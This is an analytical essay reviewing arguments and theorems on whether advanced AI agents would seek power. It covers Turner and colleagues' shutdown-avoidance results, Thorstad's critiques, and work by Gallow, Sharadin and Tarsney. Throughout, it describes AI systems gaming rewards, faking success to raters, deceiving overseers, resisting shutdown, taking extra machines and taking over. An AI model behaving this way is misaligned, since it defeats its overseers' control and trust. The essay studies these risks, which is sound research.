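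Designers sometimes reward the wrong thing. Thorstad cites an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and that put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Carlsmith describes a system trained to grasp an object using people's ratings of its attempts. It learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to the raters to have grasped the object. In each case, the designers rewarded something that usually accompanies the result they wanted, and the system produced it without that result.

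Even when the reward is right, a system can learn the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The shield-collecting system may have done this. Carlsmith describes an older case, Ackley and Littman's simulation of evolution, in which artificial creatures could hide from predators in trees. The creatures became so attracted to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them.

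Findings like these explain the start of the causal chain better than the convergence thesis does, because they show how training can produce a goal that nobody chose. Thorstad's objection is about the degree of misalignment. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but not worryingly so. He suggests two faults that would be serious enough to worry about. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it may give that harm considerable weight, but another goal can grow large enough to outweigh it.

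Suppose the computing agent values a finished job at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at minus one million. If it cares only about the job due this week, it can never gain enough to make disempowerment worthwhile. If it wants to finish as many jobs as possible, and could run two million more by taking over the world's computers, the value of those jobs swamps the penalty for disempowering humanity. Agents with these two goals would behave alike in any test that involved a single job.

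Thorstad doubts that training will produce such faults in advanced systems. In Russell's well-known example, a superintelligent AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad accepts that something like this could happen if designers had to write the goal as a bare formula. But language models understand a great deal about morality and about what people mean by their instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would consider giving people tumours if it were a superintelligent computer with this task. It refused, and gave what he regards as the correct moral reasons. He also expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, and observes that no known example comes close to the degree that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

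The chatbot's answer is weak evidence. GPT-4o is an older model, and Thorstad acknowledges that it was "far from the best model". It was also answering a question about an atrocity rather than carrying out a long task with the means to do harm, so its answer doesn't show what an agent would do. Earlier in the paper, Thorstad remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly help its cause by telling us. An honest system and a deceptive one could therefore give the same answer.

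Carlsmith had already made a more basic reply: understanding a goal is different from pursuing it. If developers trained sophisticated agents to get bananas in a world full of people, the agents might come to understand exactly what people want, and do it whenever someone offered them bananas, while still caring only about bananas. Good behaviour during training is consistent with many goals, because a system that understands its position may behave well so that its developers will release it. Carlsmith says that how often this will happen is an open empirical question, and allows that the best performers might be the systems that care about the task as their designers meant it.

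Examples of misgeneralisation do not settle the question either. Svarc notes that Shah and colleagues designed many of their cases to display misgeneralisation, and warned that these cases are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. In one case, a model that evaluates algebraic expressions asks the user a needless question before it answers. Cappelen and colleagues point to more recent experiments in which leading models deceived the people overseeing them. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He has not shown that severe misalignment is improbable, and his evidence about language models would not be enough to show it.

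### From powerful machines to powerless people

An AI that seeks a great deal of power will have opponents. Bales and colleagues give three reasons why it might succeed anyway. It might be far better than any human at the tasks that help it gain power. Software is easy to copy, so there might be a great many such systems, and they might cooperate. People might also hand over control voluntarily, as when an army lets AI fly its drones. None of these conditions follows from instrumental convergence, and they affect which plan an agent chooses as well as whether the plan works. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI will try to take over only if it sees a realistic chance of success. At the institute, the technicians can withdraw the agent's passwords or cut off the electricity. Instrumental convergence gives the agent a reason to want to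 avoid this. To predict that the technicians will fail, we need a further assumption, such as that the agent has already copied itself somewhere else or can persuade them to wait.

An AI system can succeed in gaining power without leaving people powerless. Bales distinguishes power over others, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from the power to do things, and the argument can switch between these meanings partway through. The convergence thesis is about the power to do things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and also leaves other people healthier and able to do more. So a gain in power for AI systems does not by itself mean a loss for humans. If the computing agent paid for two extra machines, it would gain power without necessarily reducing anyone else's. If it took them from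 another user, that user would lose out, though not in a way that threatens humanity.

Bales then describes three things that human disempowerment could mean. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and friendships. Disenfranchisement, which most writers on AI takeover have in mind, is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One can happen without another. On some views, an AI that could control people already dominates them, even if it never does and their daily lives don't change. If a wealthy AI directed people's work by employing them, they might still be able to live as well as they can now.

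The worse outcomes require an AI to use its power against people, so Bales looks for reasons why it would. It might want their labour, or want to stop them from interfering. But an AI weak enough to need human workers or fear human resistance may be too weak to control humanity, and one strong enough to do so may have little reason to. Bales is unsure whether there is a range in between where an AI has both the motive and the means. The AI would also have to find force more effective than trade, which is often a more efficient way for one country to benefit from another's work. An AI with no interest in controlling anybody could still do harm by taking resources that people depend on or making the world hard for them to live in.

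Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme amounts of power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. The institute's agent could take its two machines, avoid its maintenance and finish on time without gaining anything close to that much power. Anyone who predicts that it would go further has to assume that its goal extends well past the deadline and that it has abilities the job didn't require. They also have to explain why the agent would harm people to get what it wants when it might simply pay them.

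## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Several researchers have tried to prove parts of the convergence argument mathematically. A successful theorem might justify leaving out the details of particular AI systems, as Fisher's reasoning about sex ratios justifies leaving out the details of particular populations. Thorstad examines two of the best-known attempts, one about taking resources and the other about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

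### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe divided into regions, one of which people might occupy. An agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each, where its actions can use up resources or produce more. It values each region's final state separately and chooses the plan with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that eventually replaces all the resources it uses and produces extra, as when solar panels generate more energy than it took to make them.

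An agent that is indifferent to a region never does worse by taking a "cheap lunch" there. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. A third theorem shows that an agent that does care about the region will still extract resources from it if it can gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

The paper illustrates this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region contains bits marked 1, 0 or X. Turning a 1 into an X releases one unit of energy, which the agent can use to turn a 0 into a 1 anywhere. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but values them more in some regions than in others. Suppose a 1 is worth one point to it in the human region and three points elsewhere. Each time it destroys a 1 in the human region to make one elsewhere, it gains two points, so it continues for as long as it can.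 If the values were reversed, it would move resources into the human region instead.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their theorems as "not mathematically difficult" and say they did not intend the model to be surprising. Most of the conclusion comes from the assumption that the agent cares little about people. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, compares this to his own lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He also points out that designers could give the human region a high value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would reply that this might not help, because the agent would then fill the region with 1s whether or not people wanted them there. But that reply assumes the agent's goal is simple and unlike anything people want, and the theorems do not show that real agents would have such goals.

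### States, actions and rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues try to avoid assuming any particular goal. Later researchers have built several other theorems on the paper.

Their setting is the Markov decision process, which Russell also used for his coffee robot. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function scores each state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, each possible screen can be a state. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state and stays there. Turner and colleagues usually represent shutdown as a terminal state, meaning one that the agent can never leave.

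The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate, γ (gamma), determines how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives after *t* steps is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, so a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its value if γ is 0.5 and about 98 per cent if γ is 0.99. An optimal policy is one that no other policy can beat. When γ equals 1, the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, and the rewards of states it only passes through don't affect that average.

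Turner and colleagues fix the states, actions and transition rule, then ask what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions. Their argument therefore doesn't assume a particular goal.

### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, following a common view in philosophy. They define it as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

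Here *s* is the agent's present state and R(s) is the reward for being in that state. V(s, γ) is the discounted total reward that the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it followed the best policy for its reward function. E means the average over some range of reward functions. The formula subtracts the present reward because power should measure the agent's control over the future, and the agent can't change the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per future step. Without it, the total could grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

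Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in a terminal shutdown state receives the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either can take the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With three states, its power is 3/4. More options give the agent more power, but each extra option adds less than the one before.

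These figures depend on the range of reward functions. If the only goal considered is to be in the shutdown state, shutdown has the greatest power of any state. To claim that shutdown has less power in general, Turner and colleagues need a way to compare states across goals without choosing a favourable range.

### Counting the goals

The power-seeking theorems take a reward function and reassign its values to different states in every possible way. Each reassignment is a permutation of the rewards. Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three outcomes (shutdown, A or B), and its goal assigns them rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The rewards can be arranged in six ways.

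| Shutdown | A | B | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

Shutdown is best in two of the six arrangements, and avoiding it is best in the other four. With nine other outcomes and ten different rewards, shutdown has the highest reward in a tenth of the arrangements, so avoiding it is best in the remaining nine-tenths.

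The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's makes A best. So every arrangement of rewards that makes shutdown best can be paired with one that makes avoiding it best. Turner and colleagues use the same kind of pairing in their proofs.

"X ≥most Y" means that, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations make X greater than Y as make Y greater than X. The definition also covers an observer who is uncertain about the reward function and permutes a whole probability distribution over reward functions. "Most" is somewhat misleading because a tie is enough, so the nine-to-one result is much stronger than the definition requires. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also reports that the proportion of goals favouring power grows as more power is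 at stake.

The definition counts each permutation once, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice. A count of permutations is therefore not a probability unless someone can show that real agents get their goals in a way that makes the permutations about equally likely.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The paper's main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room or shut down permanently. It can't return to the start. Each room has an entrance, an upper corner and a lower corner. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either corner or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower corner, but from the upper corner it must move to the lower one on the next step.

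In the right-hand room, the agent can therefore do everything it can do in the left-hand room, and it can also stay in the upper corner. Turner and colleagues formalize this by recording how often each policy visits each state, giving less weight to later visits. F(s) is the set of all records that the agent could produce starting from state *s*. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping some pairs of state labels turns every record in F(s′) into a record in F(s). In the example, the swap exchanges each state in the left-hand room with its counterpart on the right.

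Two theorems follow from this definition, and they hold at every discount rate.

- States with more options tend to have more power. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).
- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. If the records available after action *a* contain a copy of those available after action *a′*, then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ), where P(s, a, γ) is the probability that *a* is an optimal choice in *s*. This requires that the agent can reach the states on either side only by choosing *a* or *a′* in *s*.

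Counting cases shows how weak this tendency can be. Suppose one state has a reward of 1, all the others have 0, and γ is between 0 and 1. Going left and going right are each best in three cases, when the reward is on one of the three states on that side. Shutdown is best in one case. In the remaining case, the reward is on the starting state and the choice doesn't matter.

The right-hand room gains an advantage from other reward functions. Suppose both upper corners have a reward of 1 and all other states have 0. The agent should go right, because it can collect the reward at every step there but only at every other step on the left. Swapping the two rooms leaves these rewards unchanged, so this reward function has no partner that favours going left.

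Turner and colleagues base their argument about shutdown on what they call their main result, which concerns agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Such an agent eventually settles into a pattern of states, either staying in one or moving among several. If one set of long-run patterns, D, contains a copy of another, D′, then P(D) ≥most P(D′), provided that the patterns in the two sets share no states with the agent's other useful patterns. It follows that agents tend not to settle in any particular state if they could settle in another. Since an agent can't leave the shutdown state, one that tends not to settle there must tend not to enter it.

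The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. In one position the paper describes, going left means death, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run patterns. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most permutations of the reward function, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

Thorstad goes further and claims that going left beats shutting down, in the "most" sense, at any discount rate. This is too strong. Suppose one state has a reward of −1, the others have 0, and γ is between 0 and 1. Shutting down is a mistake only when the −1 is on the shutdown state. Going left is a mistake when the −1 is on either the entrance or the lower corner, because the agent can't avoid them, so shutting down does better in this comparison by two cases to one. The error barely affects the wider argument, because in all eight cases the agent can do equally well by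 entering one room or the other. But it illustrates why the result about shutdown needs its own conditions.

### Is the result true by definition?

If power means the ability to achieve one's goals, it may seem trivial that agents who are good at achieving their goals seek power. An early version of the work was open to this criticism. In the post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner conceded that one of his results was "a bit tautological". He had claimed that courses of action that contribute more to power are more likely to be optimal. But he had calculated each contribution partly from how often that course of action was optimal, so using the result required already knowing how often each one was optimal.

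The same post gives an example in which seeking power is usually a mistake. A student can go to college, which leads to two possible careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives the student more power because it leaves all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is the right choice two times out of three.

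The final paper contains an example with the same structure. With random rewards, one position has a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3, yet moving to the more powerful one is optimal only a third of the time. Turner and colleagues' theorems are therefore not true by definition. We also can't predict an agent's next move just by working out which position would give it the most power. Turner wrote that the example ended any hope of proving that agents always head for the states with the most resources.

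### Where the theorems apply

The theorems cover optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, where the agent can always see which state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't see the full state in many real tasks and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. In his thesis, Turner extends the results to many kinds of decision procedures that are not optimal, but the extended results don't establish which goals training produces.

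Critics on an internet forum argued that the theorems have further limits, and that the paper and some related posts did not explain them properly. They said the theorems generally fail when chance affects the outcome of an action, and may fail when the agent can go round in loops or undo its actions. The final version of the paper supports some of these complaints more than others.

The definitions allow for chance, but one set of options contains a copy of another only if the probabilities match exactly. If one action has a 70 per cent chance of producing some outcome, an action with a 69 per cent chance of producing a similar outcome does not provide a copy. Turner and colleagues admit that irregular randomness can make their conditions hard to meet.

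Chance also creates a problem for the result about shutdown. Suppose that at every step, whatever the agent does, there is a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that shuts it down permanently. Over an unlimited future, an accident is certain. Every policy then has the same long-run average reward, which is the reward for shutdown, so under the main theorem the agent has no reason to avoid it. In another post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner says that hardware failures aren't worth modelling over the periods in which people train agents. That simplification is reasonable for a game of Pac-Man, but less so for a theorem about an infinite future. The theorems that hold at every discount rate might still apply if both options being compared carry the same risk of accident.

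Loops are less of a problem than the critics suggested, because the main theorem is about long-run patterns, which include loops. Both rooms in the example contain one. But a loop can still prevent the theorem from applying. Suppose one action leads to a loop of three states in which the agent can't stay still, and another leads to a hundred separate states where it can stay but no loop of three. The second action offers more options in any ordinary sense, but the theorem doesn't apply because those options don't include a copy of the three-state loop. Turner and colleagues hope that later work will cover sets of options that are only roughly similar.

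The complaint about reversible actions is mostly right about individual choices. The theorem about keeping options open has conditions that often fail when an agent can go back and choose again. There is also good reason to expect little power-seeking in such cases. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, the paper proves that the states' power differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. The main theorem still applies when some actions are reversible, but it predicts where an agent will end up rather than what it will do next.

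### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad objects that even where the theorems apply, they support the wrong premise, a problem he calls premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a claim about how far agents will go in pursuing power, but Turner and colleagues' results are most directly about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance matters mainly later, when an agent is already trying to disempower humanity and people want to switch it off.

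Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources. They suggest that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad replies that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. He adds that power in the formal sense is only the ability to achieve goals, so an agent could seek it to help people or save the whales.

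Thorstad is right that the paper doesn't prove the conjecture. Turner and colleagues say that "we do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" policies that seek power tend to disempower other agents. But the theorems can support more than he allows, because they apply to some choices about resources as well as to shutdown. Suppose the institute's computing agent must choose once and for all between keeping its ten machines and taking two more. With twelve machines it could do anything it could do with ten, by leaving two idle. If the model represents this choice as two separate sets of states, the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and taking the machines tends to be optimal, whether or not the agent plans to disempower anyone.

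This conclusion assumes that nobody reacts. If the technicians responded to the theft by cutting off the electricity, the agent could no longer do with twelve machines everything it could do with ten, and the theorem would not apply. Whoever builds the model has to decide how the technicians behave. The general model treats people as part of the rule that determines the next state, and it doesn't measure how much power they have or lose. An AI that seized the electricity supply and one that bought a generator could have the same power in the formal sense.

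Repeating the argument for more and more machines doesn't show that a catastrophe would follow either. Suppose 60 per cent of permutations favour twelve machines over ten, and 60 per cent favour fourteen over twelve. As few as 20 per cent might favour both steps, because the two groups need not be the same. Most goals could therefore favour each step of a plan while few favour the whole plan. Turner and colleagues similarly warn that their comparisons of power hold for each pair of states but not necessarily for all of them together.

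In his thesis, Turner makes the much stronger prediction that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. To derive that from the theorems, he would have to show that a takeover leads to a set of long-run outcomes containing a copy of those available without one. He would also have to account for the risk that the attempt fails and people shut the system down. The theorems would then show which choice most permutations favour, but not how the AI could carry it out.

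### Dreamland

Thorstad's other main objection is that the result could easily be reversed. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, where an agent does something harmless in each state, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room, so the same theorem implies that agents tend to go there.

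In the earlier count, with one shutdown state and nine other outcomes, the highest reward was outside shutdown in nine of every ten arrangements. If the shutdown state is replaced with 91 sheep-counting states in which the agent could stay, the highest reward will be in Dreamland in 91 per cent of the arrangements, although the agent is as harmless there as it would be if switched off.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues two unattractive choices. They could accept that agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers could remove the danger by providing one. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would realise that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them equally. But then we can no longer predict what an agent will do by counting states, and the result about shutdown also relies on counting them.

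Turner had already answered a similar objection in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. The objection was that the theorems depend on arbitrary decisions about what counts as a separate state. For example, "game over" in Pac-Man could be counted as an enormous number of different states. He replied that the way an agent receives information about its surroundings determines which states there are, so if it sees the same "game over" screen every time, there is only one "game over" state. But he conceded that if there were a vast number of distinguishable death states, an agent following an optimal policy would tend to die immediately, because dying would give it so many choices.

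He therefore accepts the first of Thorstad's alternatives, at least for an environment that contains such states. But Dreamland wouldn't necessarily make real systems safe, because the prediction is about permuted rewards, and the institute would give its agent a specific goal, such as finishing jobs. There are no finished jobs in Dreamland, so an agent with that goal would stay out, however many states Dreamland contained. Designers could try to attract the agent by adding rewards there, but any attraction would then come from the rewards rather than the number of states.

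This reply also weakens the case for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. If we can use the agent's actual goal to explain why it wouldn't enter Dreamland, we should also consider that goal before predicting that it will resist shutdown. The computing agent does have a reason to stay on, but it is the one Omohundro gave for the chess robot, which doesn't depend on counting permutations. Dreamland is therefore a good objection to treating the count as a forecast, but it doesn't refute the simpler claim that survival is useful for many goals.

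The choice of states can also make the tendency disappear. One critic imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog's contents are part of the state, no two histories lead to the same state, and in the critic's example every state has equal power. Another commenter objected that Turner had only moved the arbitrary decision to the choice of what information the agent receives. Turner answered that designers do make that choice, but once they have, the states are a matter of fact. This seems right, but it means we have to know a good deal about how a system was built before we can learn anything about it from the theorems.

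A commenter on Turner's post described a more troubling case, a sales chatbot whose reward is the money a customer pays. If some message could manipulate the customer and lead to control of most of the world's computers, the best policy might be to send it. Turner replied that this would be a fact about one reward function. In the model they were discussing, nothing in the world could limit the chatbot's ability to produce text, so most reward functions would not favour a takeover and there was no instrumental convergence. That is correct by his definition. But a company would build the chatbot with that one reward function, and it could be dangerous even though the theorems show no general tendency towards takeover.

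### The link that the theorems make precise

Turner and colleagues make one link in the causal chain much clearer, the one between having a goal and finding certain means useful. They show which features of an environment make survival or wider options useful for many goals, and they use a trade-school example to show that this is not always so. They assume that agents always choose an optimal policy, so agents in their model will pursue these means. Tarsney, who analyses power-seeking in a more abstract framework, similarly concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth" but may be of limited use for prediction.

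The theorems do not explain how a system acquires its goal, whether it plans well enough to act on these incentives, how much it takes, or how its gains become other people's losses. They also give weaker grounds than Fisher's argument does for ignoring such details, because they guarantee only that, in environments that meet their conditions, at least as many permutations favor avoiding shutdown as favor accepting it.

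## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

The power-seeking theorems describe an agent that collects rewards as it moves between states, and many possible goals don't have that form. Three philosophers have examined the convergence thesis without assuming that goals do. J. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney use decision theory, the study of rational choice. They assume that an agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Nathaniel Sharadin looks at an earlier step in the argument and asks what it means for an action to help with a goal.

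### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow represents the desires of Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent, by giving a number to every possible world, or complete way history could go. Since nobody knows these numbers, he treats them as random. He assumes that the expected value is the same for every world, that a number is as likely to fall a given distance above this value as below it, and that learning the number for one world reveals nothing about the number for another. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that this is how we should think of a superintelligence whose desires nobody has designed. He also lets Sia care about both a result and how she gets it, so different acts always lead to different worlds.

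If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. Even if one act would bring her a great deal of money, it is no more likely than the other to lead to a world she likes better.

When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a certain outcome, and two others each lead to one of two worlds on the toss of a coin. The expected utility of a coin-toss act is the average of two random numbers. An average tends to be less extreme than a single number, so it is less often the highest of the three. If the numbers follow a bell curve, as Gallow assumes for this result, the certain act is best about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent. In his own example, the three acts are best 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time. He also proves that Sia picks each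 of three acts with a probability of at least 25 per cent, and each of four with a probability of at least 12.5 per cent.

A larger bias favours acts that leave more choices for later. In one of Gallow's examples, a new prize comes up each day, and Sia can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, taking the first is best only if she prefers it to the other nine, so she waits nine times in ten. The bias appears whether she commits to a whole plan at the start or reconsiders at every step.

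For a similar reason, Sia will often keep her present desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that would make her choose *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two random numbers, while changing them gives her only one, so if all three numbers come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times in three. This is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms, and some philosophers dispute it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because dropping a goal is not a failure to take the means to any goal the agent still has. Gallow's result avoids this objection only because Sia uses her present desires to compare the two futures before she changes anything.

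Gallow denies that these biases make catastrophe the default outcome. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either. Similarly, Sia could be very unlikely to exterminate humanity, even if she is more likely to do that than to take up gardening. The biases also may not favour harming people. A plan to eliminate humanity leaves a lot to chance, because it depends on how people respond. A future without people might offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. And people might threaten her desires in some ways but serve them in others.

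A bias towards more choices can make an agent more likely to risk death. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with a round of roulette, so if Sia's desires are random, she will tend to play.

Gallow's failure to find a bias towards resources or technology is less telling. When he posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, a commenter argued that if improving technology early made an agent's later actions more effective, most random desires would favour doing so. Gallow replied that plans that begin by gaining power are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in that case. The commenter objected that he had compared complete plans when he should have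 compared first steps. In the example of the ten prizes, Sia is as likely to prefer the first prize to the second as the other way round, yet she almost always begins by waiting. Similarly, improving technology might be the first step in most agents' best plans, even if either of any two complete plans is equally likely to be the better one. Gallow has therefore shown that the case for a bias towards resources is incomplete, but not that there is no such bias.

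Other commenters doubted that Sia's desires for different worlds would be independent, since an agent that values one world will usually value similar ones. If the nine later prizes are nearly identical, Sia will prefer either all of them to the first or none of them, so she will wait only about half the time.

### Useful compared with what?

Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that we can't assess this claim without an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither of the two main accounts supports the claim.

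On the more familiar account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable than some baseline, but philosophers have struggled to find a suitable baseline. The probability of success if the agent does nothing doesn't work, because doing nothing can promote a goal but can't raise the probability above that baseline. For example, a job applicant might get the job only if he makes no further contact with the employer. The probability before the agent acts doesn't work either. Sharadin describes a conscientious academic who has a 91 per cent chance of tenure because he will probably publish regularly. Publishing only now and then would give him a 75 per cent chance, so on this account it would hinder his goal, even though publishing nothing would leave him almost no chance.

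Sharadin's solution is to say that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action, which must always be named. Such a comparison can be true and sound alarming without giving anyone a reason to worry. For example, Brett is more likely to achieve almost any goal by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but this is a reason to fear him only if he is likely to face that choice.

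For almost any goal, acquiring extreme amounts of resources is better than acquiring none. But agents will rarely have only those two options, and Sharadin suggests that we could ensure they have a third by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. Sharadin rejects the much more worrying claim that nearly every goal favours extreme amounts over moderate ones. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class should not try to get a million.

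Bostrom might reply that the million helps a little even with the gum, since the buyer could lose a dollar or find that the price has gone up. Sharadin answers this when he discusses open-ended goals such as calculating the digits of pi. More resources may always help with such a goal, but pursuing them is difficult and can go badly wrong, so seeking a moderate amount may be the better plan. Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he values the money less than the time it would take to get it. Some people have told him that acquiring wealth would have smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks are small has already assumed something about its desires.

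That answer is only partly convincing. The chance of failure depends on an agent's abilities and opponents as well as its desires. Sharadin's objection is weakest for an agent that could acquire enormous resources with little risk.

On the other account, an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better. Each grain of sand that an agent counts brings the world closer to one in which it has counted them all, but acquiring a fortune promotes a goal only if the fortune is part of that goal. This is a weak objection to Bostrom, because the same reasoning implies that buying a train ticket does nothing to promote the goal of seeing a friend. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of this account usually add that an action can also promote a goal by making success more likely, which again requires naming an alternative to compare the action with.

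### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney builds the comparison into his definitions. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses, at others chance determines what happens, and every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, such as 50 per cent to A, 30 to B and 20 to C. At any position in the tree, the agent can choose among a set of lotteries by adopting different plans. It has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

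Tarsney's "random agent" assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and the whole assignment is drawn from a probability distribution. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change an assignment's probability. Every region of possible assignments has a positive probability, but there is no chance that the agent is indifferent between all the outcomes. When two options are equally good, the agent picks at random. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that utilities are independent or that high ones are as likely as low ones.

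He then defines three strengths of convergence for any ranking of positions. A ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. He proves the following results for four senses of power.

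| Sense of power | What the more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that the other position offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery that the other offers, with room to shift its probabilities in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion, once we swap some of the outcomes in the other position's lotteries | Weak |
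| Permuted interiority | Interiority, once we swap some of the outcomes in the other position's lotteries | Strict |

Suppose an agent can move to a position where it can get either A or B, or to one where it can get only A. An agent that prefers B chooses the first position. An agent that prefers A can get it from either position, so it picks at random. If an agent is equally likely to prefer A or B, and is never indifferent between them, it chooses the first position three times in four. This is a case of inclusion, because the first position offers everything the second does and one more option. The preference for power is strict but not absolute, because the extra option is sometimes worthless to the agent.

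Interiority removes that exception. Suppose one position gives A, B and C a one-in-three chance each, while another lets the agent raise any one of them to 40 per cent and lower the other two to 30. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the three does better with the second position, because it can move some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Money, energy or computing capacity might give an agent this kind of power if it helps with whatever the agent wants to do.

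These two relations are very hard to satisfy, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. An agent that can have A or B seems more powerful than one that can have only C, though neither set of options contains the other. Tarsney handles such cases by swapping outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do with their permutations of rewards. If we swap C with A, the second agent's only option becomes A, which is in the first agent's set.

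This makes more positions comparable but weakens the prediction. Suppose that going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap A and B, the lottery for going up becomes the first of these, so going down confers more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers A to B will go up and one that prefers B to A will go down. These preferences are equally likely, so a random agent does not tend to seek the extra power.

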